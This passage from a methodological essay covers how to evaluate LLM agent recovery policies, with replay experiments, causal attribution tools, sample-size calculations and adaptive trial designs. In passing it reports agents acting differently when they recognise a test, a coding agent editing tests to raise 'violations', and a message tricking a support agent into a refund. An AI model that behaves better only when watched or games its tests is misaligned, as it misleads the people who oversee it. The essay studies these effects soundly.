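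However, a single pair identifies a rescue only if the agent would always behave the same way from that state. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success from a certain state, whatever the harness does. If the evaluator continues it once under each option, a quarter of the pairs will look like rescues and a quarter like harms. Xiao and colleagues avoided this by having the model always choose its most likely next piece of text. Even then, a small change in wording can lead an agent to act differently, so some of the 19 changed outcomes may have had little to do with the information in the refresh.

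### Refreshing an out-of-date observation

The experiments used ALFWorld, a simulation in which an agent does household tasks by typing actions and reading descriptions of the results. The agent ran on Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. Run each task normally, without any injected error.
2. Run it again, and a quarter of the way through, replace one observation with the one from two actions earlier. The household itself stays the same.
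3. Let the agent take zero, one, two or four more actions. This is the recovery delay.
4. Continue from that point with and without a refresh, which performs a "look" action and adds the result to the agent's history.

They also tested refreshes when the observation was correct, to see whether checking unnecessarily does damage. The complete primary cohort contained every task that was long enough for the experiment, 106 in all:

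| Observation | Rescues | Harms | Change in success (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions out of date | 17 | 10 | +6.6 | −2.8 to 16.0 |
| Correct | 2 | 6 | −3.8 | −9.4 to 0.9 |

Neither average is clearly different from zero. The gap between them is 10.4 points, with an interval that starts at zero. In a second cohort of 100 tasks, refreshing gained 4 points with out-of-date observations and made no net difference with correct ones, but that gap could also be due to chance. The evidence that refreshing helps on average is therefore weak. Although the average effect was modest with out-of-date observations, refreshing changed 27 outcomes, more than a third of them for the worse.

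The results were clearer among the 93 primary tasks that the agent had completed in its normal run. When the observation was correct, an immediate refresh lowered success by 6.5 points (interval −11.8 to −2.2). But this subset exaggerates the damage, because the agent had already succeeded on these tasks without a refresh, so refreshing could lower the success rate but not raise it.

On the same 93 tasks, refreshing an out-of-date observation helped more than refreshing a correct one, by 14.0, 18.3, 15.1 and 14.0 points at delays of zero, one, two and four actions. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the value of recovery depends on timing. That is plausible, but these figures are poor evidence for it, since the interval for the zero-delay figure alone runs from 2 to 25 points.

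### Hiding the result, or only asking for a new plan

A refresh has several parts. The harness performs an extra action, the history gets longer, and the agent reads a new description of its surroundings. To separate these, the researchers added two controls. One performed the same query but hid the result from the agent. The other asked the agent to re-plan using only what it already knew. The table shows the change in success across 67 tasks, in percentage points:

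| Intervention | Correct observation, no delay | Out-of-date observation, four actions later |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh | −9.0 | +13.4 |
| Refresh with the result hidden | −6.0 | +10.4 |
| Request to re-plan | −14.9 | +1.5 |

Hiding the result removed little of the benefit. The full refresh rescued ten tasks, and the version with the result hidden rescued eight of those. On the 65 tasks where both could run, the full refresh did 3.1 points better, with an interval of −4.6 to 10.8.

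Up-to-date information may still be useful despite this result. Only one observation was wrong, so after four more actions the agent had probably seen enough newer results to correct the error. The extra query may also have interrupted a repetitive pattern of actions. An evaluator who had tested only the full refresh would probably have attributed the whole gain to the new information.

The request to re-plan produced a net gain of one task when the observation was out of date and a net loss of ten when it was correct. Such a request can therefore lead an agent to replace a good plan with a worse one, and a test limited to runs with errors would not detect this harm.

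Other research suggests that new plans depend on good feedback. In *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation*, Chong, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repeatedly rewrite programs for graphics processors. They froze the program at each round and varied only the feedback the agent received before planning its next revision. If they had restarted the whole process with different feedback, the runs would have produced increasingly different programs, making the effect of the feedback itself hard to isolate.

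Writing an explicit plan lowered success when the agent had no tool feedback and raised success when the agent had it. Shuffling the feedback between programs lowered success for all the models tested, although the amount of text stayed the same. These results concern the next version of the program, so they do not show whether better feedback in one round leads to a better final program.

### A selective rule for refreshing

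In live use, the harness has to decide whether to refresh before either continuation has run. Xiao and colleagues used their paired runs to train a rule for making this decision. Three simple statistical models estimate the chance that the agent has received a wrong observation, its chance of success without a refresh (p₀) and its chance with one (p₁). The models use signs available at the time, such as repeated actions and a lack of progress.

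The rule then calculates

score = p₁(1 − p₀) − λ × p₀(1 − p₁)

The first term is high when the run is likely to fail without a refresh and succeed with one. The second is high in the opposite case, and λ sets its weight as a penalty. With λ = 1, the score is p₁ − p₀. The researchers used λ = 2, which makes the rule more cautious. If a refresh would raise the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.80, the score is 0.32 − 2 × 0.12 = 0.08, so the rule allows a refresh. If it would raise the chance from 0.80 to 0.85, the score is 0.17 − 2 × 0.12 = −0.07, so the rule does not allow a refresh, despite the expected gain.

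The two terms are not the true probabilities of rescue and harm, because p₀ and p₁ do not determine how often the same run would change from failure to success. The rule also requires a high probability of a wrong observation. It checks one, two and four actions after the possible error, and refreshes at most once.

The researchers tested the rule on 75 new tasks, each with four kinds of observation, making 300 runs:

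| Observation | Success without refreshing | Success with the rule | Rescues | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81.33% | 81.33% | 0 | 0 |
| One action out of date | 68.00% | 69.33% | 1 | 0 |
| Two actions out of date | 60.00% | 69.33% | 9 | 2 |
| Missing | 72.00% | 73.33% | 1 | 0 |
| All | 70.33% | 73.33% | 11 | 2 |

The selective rule gained 3 points overall over never refreshing, with an interval of 0.7 to 5.7, so it is probably better. It is less clear whether predicting the benefit of a refresh works better than just detecting the error. A simpler rule that refreshed whenever the observation looked wrong, about as often as the selective rule, gained 2 points. The 1-point difference between the two rules has an interval of −0.7 to 2.7.

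The gain also depends on the test's mix of runs, three-quarters of which contained an error. If only one run in ten contained an error, and the three kinds of error were equally common, the gain would be about 0.4 points. False alarms would then matter more. The rule never refreshed in the 75 runs with correct observations, but with so few runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be around 4%.

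### Why a label in a transcript does not establish a cause

Paired continuations can also test explanations of failure. Labeling a finished transcript cannot show whether a problem caused the failure or merely accompanied it. For example, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), a study of 150 transcripts, reports that failures to verify work are also frequent in successful runs.

To test a claim that something in an agent's history made it fail, Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose freezing a run partway through, changing only the part of the history named in the explanation, and letting the agent continue with each version. They describe four kinds of change:

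- repair the errors in the history
- attribute the same text to a different source, such as a tool instead of the agent
- replace the history with neutral text of the same length
- insert an error that did not occur

The second kind of change can have large effects. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) gave models the same wrong claims, presented either as their own earlier reasoning or as coming from a user, tool or memory. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp's summary, changing the source raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points.

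Repairing the history is harder if the error also changed the environment. If an agent deleted a file by mistake, and the evaluator removes the deletion from the history but leaves the file missing, the agent faces a situation that could never have arisen naturally. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the evaluator must also restore the file, or start from a state saved before the deletion.

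### Tracing a failure to one step

Causal Agent Replay, Shah's tool for replaying failed runs, tests individual steps. It keeps everything before a chosen step fixed, has the model make that step's decision again, and lets the run continue. Repeating this many times shows how often the run still fails. Causal Agent Replay can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model.

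The difficulty is that re-running one step also re-runs every later one. Suppose a message tricks a customer-service agent into issuing a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Assume that the lookup always gives the same result and that the agent falls for the trick 40% of the time. Repeating the run from each step would give:

| Step re-run first | Runs that still end in a refund | Change from the failed run |
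|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40% | −60 points |
| Decide to refund | 40% | −60 points |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The lookup appears as important as the decision only because repeating the lookup gives the agent another chance to decide. Shah therefore uses a "point-of-commitment" rule, which selects the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, in this case the decision.

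The selected step is the last good chance to avoid the failure, and it may come well after the original mistake. Which step is selected can depend on the number of repetitions. If the agent had a 5% chance of stopping itself just before issuing the refund, 20 repetitions would probably be too few to detect this, and the rule would still pick the earlier decision. With 1,000 repetitions, it would pick the step that issues the refund.

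Suppose a run fails only if both of its decisions go wrong, and each independently goes wrong 30% of the time. If the evaluator keeps both wrong decisions, the run always fails. If the evaluator keeps one and re-runs the other, the run fails 30% of the time, and if the evaluator re-runs both, it fails 9% of the time. Re-running from the first decision, which re-runs both, lowers the failure rate by 91 points, and re-running only the second lowers it by 70. These reductions add up to 161 points, although the total reduction is only 91.

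Shah's second method divides the effect using Shapley values, a technique from game theory for sharing credit. It averages what each wrong decision adds over the different orders in which the evaluator could restore them:

- restored first, it raises the failure rate from 9% to 30%, or by 21 points
- restored second, it raises the failure rate from 30% to 100%, or by 70 points
- the average is 45.5 points, and the two decisions' shares add up to 91

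In a test with this structure, the method estimated 44 and 45 points for the two decisions and about zero for an irrelevant third step. The point-of-commitment rule also found the right step in a separate test. But both tests used small synthetic models, and Shah had built the answer into them. The tests show that the calculations work. They don't measure how often the tool finds the cause of a real agent's failure.

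### Testing a corrected step

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for a correction that would have made a failed run succeed. For each step, a model proposes up to three slightly edited versions, and the method works out how the rest of the run would have gone. If any version leads to success, the step counts as responsible for the failure. Across four benchmarks, the method found repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs.

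Many of these repairs were never executed. The researchers ran the edited code for the 201 repairs on a programming benchmark. For the 181 repairs on two web-search benchmarks, a model predicted whether the edited run would have succeeded. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the researchers checked the remaining 173 repairs, which were for maths problems. A manual audit of 30 repairs from each web-search benchmark found about 91% correct for one and about 86% for the other.

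The model proposing the edits also saw the correct answer. Without the answer, the repair rate fell by 21 percentage points on one web benchmark and 6 on the other. Some successful edits may therefore have drawn on the answer instead of correcting the agent's actual mistake.

When the agent's later steps vary from run to run, an edited run can also succeed by luck. If a failed run would succeed 30% of the time when continued again without changes, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three useless edits, each tried once, would appear to work. *ReplayRCA* (2026) controls for this with a placebo. It restores the run, lets the agent repeat its original action, and continues from there with fresh samples. The effect of a correction is its success rate minus the placebo's.

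Methods that start only from failed runs can show where a correction helps, but not where it does harm. Suppose a team finds that a certain correction would have rescued a quarter of its failed runs and builds it into the harness. The correction might also spoil runs that would have succeeded. To measure this, the team has to save states from successful runs too.

### Checking that the restored run is the same run

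All these comparisons depend on restoring the saved state correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed script chose every action, so no language model could add variation. They restored each of 24 saved states five times. The five restored runs agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run's continuation in 9 cases at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one.

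The snapshots had left out the environment's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided whether each tool call failed. The random-number generator produces a fixed sequence from a given starting value. By the time of the snapshot, the original run was partway through the sequence, but the restored copies started again from the beginning. They all received the same wrong numbers, so comparing them with one another could not reveal the error. When the researchers saved and restored the position in the sequence, all 24 states matched the original run at both failure rates.

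The final grades never differed, because the script retried failed calls until they worked, so checking only final outcomes would have missed the problem. A language-model agent might give up or re-plan after an extra failure, but nobody has measured how much such differences change its behaviour.

Despite an error of this kind, an evaluator can still compare two options if both continuations start from the same restored copy. But the result then describes a slightly different run from the one the evaluator meant to explain.

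How faithful a replay appears also depends on what the evaluator compares. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated apps. The table shows how many replays matched the originals under two sets of checks:

| Checks | Ordinary replay | Random generator reset before every interaction |
|---|---|---|
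| Printed text, database changes and test results | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test results only | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the ordinary replays that failed the stricter checks differed only in the printed expiry times of login tokens. This difference hardly matters when re-executing fixed code, but a live agent would read the times and might react to them.

Two replays that passed every check could still continue differently. In one case, Liu and Lu ran the same short program in two replays that had passed. The program logged out of a music app and then tried to edit a playlist with an earlier login token. The edit worked in one replay and failed in the other because the checks had not covered which tokens were in use. This single case does not show how common such differences are.

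Snapshots can also miss changes outside the area they cover. *AgentRewind* (2026) saves an agent's working folder after each step, but it can undo edits and deletions only for the files it tracks. Restoring a folder would not recall an email or reverse a payment, so tests of such actions need simulated services that the evaluator can also reset.

### A checklist for restored runs

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that evaluators publish a replay certificate, a measured rate at which continuations from a restored state agree with a reference run. They say that none of the earlier studies of agent failures they examined reports one. Their recommendations, with additions from the other studies, amount to the following checklist:

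1. Save the agent's history, the environment and the state of the running software, including the position of any random-number generator.
2. Restore several copies, and check that their contents and final grades agree.
3. Continue a restored copy with nothing changed, and compare it with a separate reference. This can be the original run or one rebuilt by executing all the earlier actions again.
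4. Use the same agent, settings and model provider as in the real experiment.
5. Set the required level of agreement in advance, and state what the comparison covers, such as tool results, database contents or only final grades.
6. Introduce a few known differences to confirm that the check detects them.
7. Report every attempted restoration, including those that crashed.

The third item exposed the random-number problem. Evaluators who use recorded tool responses instead of live tools also need a rule for handling unrecorded calls, which the agent may make after an intervention. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends setting this rule beforehand.

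### When the model does not repeat itself

The model is often the hardest part of a run to reproduce. Shah explains that a hosted model can give different answers to the same request even when set to choose its most likely text. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on how the provider groups requests. These differences can change a word, which then changes what follows.

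Using the same seed, the starting value for random choices, does not always reproduce a model's output. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, none of four replies matched the original, while all 34 matched on a server they controlled. Controlling the settings is not always enough either. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026), a repeated run with matching seeds differed from the completed part of the original, so the researchers kept the whole new run instead of attaching its ending to the old beginning.

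With such models, the evaluator should continue each saved state several times under each option and compare the distributions of outcomes. Suppose re-planning succeeds in 9 of 10 continuations from one state, and retrying succeeds in 6 of 10. The estimated effect at that state is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 18. The estimate from one state is therefore imprecise, but averaging over many states can give a precise one. The evaluator can no longer label a particular run as a rescue, but can still look for types of state where an option tends to help or harm.

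Exact agreement is impossible in the replay check, so the evaluator compares the success rate of unchanged restored runs with that of reference runs. The two rates should agree within a margin set in advance. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small test would often fail to detect a real one.

In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) measured how much time a checkpoint saves after a crash, using a coding agent whose software offered no way to set a seed. For each of 24 combinations of checkpoint and crash, they ran the recovery in two pairs, once with the checkpoint and once without it in each pair, in random order. In 5 of the 24, the two pairs did not favour the same option, so they added a third pair, following a rule they had set beforehand.

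Across the ten tasks where recovery succeeded, the first checkpoint saved 100 seconds on average (interval 72 to 131). Adding a second checkpoint one step later made no clear difference, although it preserved about 42 seconds of the agent's original work. A recovering agent works out its next steps again, so the original timings did not predict how long recovery would take.

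## Choosing the number of runs and confirming the selected policy

All of these designs leave a margin of error, so the evaluator has to decide how many runs to do. In the worked example, the closest competitor to "start with B, then re-plan" (0.85) is "start with A, then re-plan" (0.70), a gap of 0.15. A common target is an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size (80% power) and a 5% risk of reporting a gap when there is none.

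### Comparing two policies directly

Suppose for now that every run uses a different task, so that the runs are independent. Policies with values V₁ and V₂ then each need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [V₁(1 − V₁) + V₂(1 − V₂)] / (V₁ − V₂)²

runs. The 1.96 sets the 5% error, the 0.84 sets the 80% power, and the square bracket adds the variances of a single run under each policy. For the two re-planning policies,

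n = 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.21) / 0.0225 ≈ 118

or 236 runs in total. The version of this formula in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* pools the two success rates when setting the error, and gives 121 per policy.

A gap of 15 points is unusually large. The selective recovery rule, for example, gained 3 points. Smaller gaps need many more runs:

| Policies compared | Runs per policy |
|---|---|
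| 0.85 and 0.70 | 118 |
| 0.80 and 0.70 | 291 |
| 0.75 and 0.70 | 1,248 |
| 0.72 and 0.70 | 8,077 |

### The cost of the sequential trial

In the proposed SMART, runs that succeed at once have a weight of 2 and re-randomised runs have a weight of 4. If the evaluator estimates a policy's value by dividing the weighted sum of outcomes by the total weight, the variance of the estimate is the average of weight² × (Y − V)², divided by the number of runs in the trial, where Y is a run's outcome and V is the policy's value. Each entry below multiplies a group's share of the trial by its squared weight and by the squared difference between its outcome and V.

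| Runs that agree with the policy | B, then re-plan | A, then re-plan |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded at once | 0.25 × 4 × 0.0225 = 0.0225 | 0.30 × 4 × 0.09 = 0.108 |
| Rescued by re-planning | 0.0875 × 16 × 0.0225 = 0.0315 | 0.025 × 16 × 0.09 = 0.036 |
| Failed after re-planning | 0.0375 × 16 × 0.7225 = 0.4335 | 0.075 × 16 × 0.49 = 0.588 |
| Total | 0.4875 | 0.732 |

The trial therefore needs 7.85 × (0.4875 + 0.732) / 0.0225, or about 425 runs. Most of the variance comes from the small group of runs that failed after re-planning, because they have large weights and lie far from the average.

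Using the observed rates of immediate success and rescue is more efficient. The variance for each policy is then

2 × [(1 − r)² × p(1 − p) + 2(1 − p) × r(1 − r)]

divided by the number of runs. This comes to 0.465 for B and 0.57 for A, so about 361 runs are enough. *SMARTAR*, a software package for planning SMARTs, offers sample-size calculations for both approaches. It calls the second one G-computation and uses it by default.

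A shortcut often used in planning SMARTs multiplies each policy's variance by 2 − p, to allow for the share of participants who are randomised a second time. Here it gives only 339 runs, enough for about 71% power in the weighted analysis. The shortcut assumes that outcomes vary as much among initial failures as among all runs, but in this example they vary more among initial failures, because the immediate successes all have the same outcome.

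| Design | Total runs |
|---|---|
| Run the two re-planning policies directly | 236 |
| SMART, using observed rates | about 361 |
| SMART, dividing by the total of the weights | about 425 |
| Run all four policies directly | 472 |
| SMART, dividing by the number of runs | about 1,390 |

The SMART needs 10–24% fewer runs than running all four policies, provided the evaluator analyses it well. Each immediate success counts towards two policies, but B succeeds immediately only half the time, which limits the saving. This saving could be valuable in a medical trial that takes years to recruit patients, but for an agent that costs 1.4 cents per run, saving 111 runs is worth about $1.55. A team that cares only about the two re-planning policies should run them directly.

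The SMART becomes more attractive when runs are expensive or there are many follow-ups to compare. But if the evaluator can restore saved states faithfully, a cheaper option than the SMART is to run each first action 118 times and continue every failure twice, once with a retry and once with a re-plan. This takes 236 runs and about 106 extra continuations, and gives each of the four policies 118 outcomes.

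### Several runs of the same task

Most agent benchmarks repeat each task, and the repeats tend to agree. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. If an evaluator runs each of *k* tasks *m* times and the intraclass correlation is ρ, the variance of the average score is

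V(1 − V) / (km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

When ρ is 0, repeats are as good as new tasks. When ρ is 1, they add nothing.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, shows how strong the agreement can be. Its baseline agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each, four times in each of two sessions. It never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so only 35 had mixed results. Variation within tasks made up 34% of the variance that independent runs would have, which implies that ρ is about 0.66. One session of 512 runs therefore has three possible standard errors:

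| Assumption | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| The score describes only these 128 tasks | 1.0 |
| All 512 runs are independent | 1.75 |
| The 128 tasks are a sample of similar tasks | about 3.0 |

The last figure is calculated from the published ones. Treating the runs as independent overstates how much the score would change if the same tasks were run again, and understates how much it would change with new tasks.

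Randomising within tasks makes a comparison of policies less vulnerable, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel, as in the matched runs described earlier. But the gap between policies may also vary from task to task. If re-planning is especially helpful on one task, ten runs of that task are not ten independent pieces of evidence that it helps in general.

This matters for the randomised reviews in the simulated shop. Sawarni and colleagues ran 228 tasks ten times each and treated the 2,280 runs as independent. They allowed for the dependence between decisions in one run, but not between runs of one task. Because the harness randomised reviews within every run, the intervals for the effects of reviews are still about right if reviews help equally on all tasks. If the effects vary, the intervals are too narrow. The following rough margins are for a type of call that appears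 once in every run, when half the runs succeed:

| How the effect of a review varies | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Same effect on every task | ±4.1 points |
| Standard deviation of 20 points across the 228 tasks | ±4.8 points |
| The same, but each variant shares the effect of its original task | ±5.4 points |

The last row is relevant because half of the 228 tasks are variants of the other half. The problem would be worse for a plain success rate, because differences in task difficulty do not cancel. If ρ were 0.66 in the shop too, the margin for an average over all 2,280 runs would be ±5.4 points instead of ±2.1. The researchers could correct for this without new runs by adding up each task's contributions before calculating the variance.

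The task becomes the unit of analysis when all of its runs receive the same policy. This happens if the evaluator assigns policies to tasks instead of runs, or if the agent carries notes from one run of a task to the next. With ten runs per task and ρ at 0.66, each policy needs about 820 runs, spread over 82 tasks, instead of 118. One run on each of 118 tasks would give the same precision, so adding new tasks is usually a better use of the budget than repeating old ones.

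### Testing many policies at once

Four policies allow six pairwise comparisons. If all four were equally good and the evaluator tested each pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding would be about 20%. Dividing the 5% threshold by six keeps that chance to at most 5%, but raises the number of runs needed to detect a 15-point gap from 118 per policy to 182.

An evaluator who wants to find the best policy does not need all six comparisons. *Power Analysis in a SMART Design* (Artman, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2018) uses a method called multiple comparisons with the best, which keeps every policy whose estimate is not clearly below the highest one. The resulting set contains the true best policy with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The calculation accounts for some policies sharing participants.

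If the SMART had only 100 runs and its estimates happened to equal the true values, the set would contain B with re-planning and both policies that start with A, and would exclude only B with a retry. With 800 runs, only B with re-planning would remain. When several policies remain, the team can choose the cheapest or simplest. Artman and colleagues recommend making a trial large enough that it will probably exclude every policy that is worse than the best by an amount that matters in practice.

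Repeated checks during a trial are another form of multiple testing. If an evaluator tests the results five times at the 5% level and stops at the first significant difference, the false-positive rate is about 14%. *Interim monitoring of sequential multiple assignment randomized trials using partial information* (Manschot, Laber and Davidian, 2023) provides stricter thresholds for stopping SMARTs early. Its method also uses data from participants who are still partway through the trial, although this adds little when a run takes only minutes.

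### Why the winner's score is too high

The policy with the highest estimate usually leads partly by luck. Suppose a team tests ten policies that all have a true value of 0.70, with 100 independent runs each. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.046, and the highest estimate will average about 0.77. With 400 runs each, it will still average about 0.735. A correction for multiple testing reduces false claims that the winner is better than the others, but does not remove the upward bias in the winner's estimate.

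The same thing happens when a team adjusts a rule's threshold or rewrites a prompt until the results improve. Each version is another candidate, even if the team never lists it as one.

The remedy is to select the policy on one set of tasks and test it on another:

1. Divide the tasks into two sets before running anything, and keep variants of a task together.
2. Use the first set to compare candidates, choose thresholds and refine the wording of prompts.
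3. Freeze the chosen policy, including the prompts, model versions and limits on tool calls.
4. Write down the comparison policy, the outcome and the number of runs.
5. Run both policies on the second set, in random order, and report the result whatever it is.

Confirmation requires separate tasks, not just separate runs of the same tasks, because a rule fitted to some runs of a task may have an advantage in that task's other runs. The comparison policy must also be run on the new tasks, since they may be easier or harder than the original ones. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* handles this well by running the baseline in the same job queue as the candidates in every round of screening and confirmation.

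Selecting a policy takes far fewer runs than showing that it is better. With 41 independent runs of each of the four policies, B with re-planning would come first more than 90% of the time. The team could then test whether it beats A with re-planning, using 118 runs of each on new tasks. This would take 400 runs in total, compared with 472 if all four policies were run 118 times each. The estimate from the second set of runs would have no selection bias.

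The gap seen in the first set is probably inflated, so the team should size the confirmation trial for a smaller one. If the winner led by 15 points but the team suspects that 5 of them were luck, it should plan for a gap of 10 points and use about 291 runs per policy.

### Shifting runs towards better policies during the trial

Instead of keeping the odds of assignment fixed, a response-adaptive SMART shifts them towards options that have done well. The usual method is Thompson sampling, which links an option's chance of assignment to the current probability that it is part of the best policy. I-SPY2.2, a breast cancer trial, uses this method with real patients. Norwood, Yau and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2.2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial*, describe how it works:

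1. Begin with a period of equal odds.
2. From the results so far, calculate a range of plausible values for each success rate.
3. Draw one value for each rate at random, and work out which complete policy would be best if those values were true.
4. Repeat this many times. The share of draws in which an option belongs to the best policy is its probability ρ, a different quantity from the correlation above.
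5. Set each option's odds in proportion to ρ^ψ, where ψ is between 0 and 1.

Setting ψ to 0 gives equal odds, and setting it to 1 uses the probabilities themselves. If B has a 90% chance of being the better start, B receives 90% of new runs at ψ = 1 and 75% at ψ = 0.5. When a patient needs a second treatment, the method repeats the calculation with the newest data, taking the first treatment into account.

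In one of the simulations, the drug with the better early results was the wrong one to start with, like action A in the worked example. It produced a complete response (no remaining cancer at surgery) in 40% of patients after the first stage, compared with 30% for the other drug. But the best policy starting with the other drug reached 71%, and the best policy starting with the early leader reached only 56%. After the initial period, the odds briefly moved towards the early leader and then reversed as final outcomes arrived. The averages over 5,000 simulated trials of 200 patients were:

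| | Equal odds | Thompson sampling (ψ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete response, all patients | 59.0% | 61.8% |
| Treatment matched the best policy | 24.4% | 37.7% |
| Treatment matched the worst policy | 25.7% | 18.5% |

The gain is small: about six more patients out of 200 responded. This is partly because the simulations gave every option at least a 5% chance of assignment, so that no option disappeared from the trial. The adaptive trials also identified the best policy more often.

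Norwood and colleagues found that, under adaptation, estimates of the best policy's value were mostly too low. One reason is that a policy with a few unlucky early results receives fewer runs, so the low estimate takes longer to correct. Confidence intervals also tended to contain the true value less often when adaptation was more aggressive. Reweighting the data reduced the bias, and milder adaptation usually lost little or no precision. *Adaptive randomization methods for sequential multiple assignment randomized trials (smarts)* adds that misleading early results can leave the randomization odds "stuck" in favour of a worse option.

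Changes over time can also bias comparisons between agent policies. Suppose two policies are equally good, and halfway through the trial the provider updates the model, raising success from 0.70 to 0.80 under both. If the first policy receives half of the runs before the update and 90% afterwards, its average is 0.76 and the other's is 0.72, so a simple comparison of success rates would wrongly favor the first. Weighting each run by the inverse of its probability of assignment to the policy it received corrects this.

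In a simulated shop, a failed run harms nobody, so giving each candidate policy equal odds is usually better. Adapting the odds as results arrive makes more sense in live use, where each failure affects a customer, or when there are many candidates and most are probably poor. If the odds adapt, the harness can draw a complete policy at the start of each run, because few new results will arrive before a short run ends.

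### From the test to live use

A well-run confirmation trial establishes the policy's value for one version of the agent on one collection of tasks. In live use, the version or the tasks can differ, and the agent may also behave differently because it is no longer being tested.

A new model may benefit less from the policy. In the worked example, starting with B succeeds with probability 0.55 + 0.30*q* if the agent re-plans unprompted after a fraction *q* of its failures. Forcing a re-plan raises success from 0.58 to 0.85 for a model that re-plans unprompted 10% of the time, a gain of 27 points, but from 0.82 to 0.85 for one that does so 90% of the time, a gain of only 3. A team should therefore repeat the confirmation trial, including the group without the rule, whenever it changes the model. Detecting a 3-point gain would take about 2,400 runs per group, so the team may have to settle for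 showing that the rule does no serious harm.

In the simulated shop, the average benefit of reviewing read calls appeared to differ even between the two small models that Sawarni and colleagues tested, so the results may not carry over to a much stronger model.

The ranking of two policies can reverse if the mix of tasks in live use differs from the mix in the test. Suppose two-thirds of the test tasks are address changes, on which B with re-planning succeeds 95% of the time, and the rest are refunds, on which it succeeds 65% of the time. A with re-planning succeeds 70% of the time on both. B's overall success rate on the test is 85% and A's is 70%, but A would do better in a shop where address changes make up less than a sixth of requests. If the team knows the live mix, it can estimate each policy's value separately for each type of task and average the estimates, weighted by each type's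 share of live requests. This does not work for types of request that are missing from the test.

The average effect also depends on which situations arise within tasks. In the coding experiment by Sawarni and colleagues, encouraging the agent to edit the tests raised violations by 5.7 points (interval 2.3 to 9.2) when its code already passed at least 80% of the tests, and by 0.3 points (interval −1.7 to 2.2) when it passed fewer than half. If all failed submissions fell into these two groups, the average effect would be 1.4 points with a fifth of them in the first group and 4.6 points with four-fifths.

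An agent that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it does with real customers. Randomisation does not correct for this, because every group in the trial would contain the same unusually careful agent. Suppose an agent re-plans unprompted after 90% of its failures in the simulated shop but only 10% in live use. The trial would estimate that forced re-planning adds 3 points, when it would add 27 in live use, and the team might discard a valuable rule. How often this happens with re-planning is unknown, and the shop experiment was not designed to measure it.

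The team can look for such a difference by comparing how often the agent re-plans after the same kinds of error in the test and in live logs. A large gap would be a warning, although differences between the tasks could also cause it. A stronger check is to randomly assign the frozen policy to a small share of live sessions, as Agent Arena does with models. The team should first decide how much harm would stop the trial and how to score outcomes without a benchmark's answer key, for example by checking a random sample of orders by hand.
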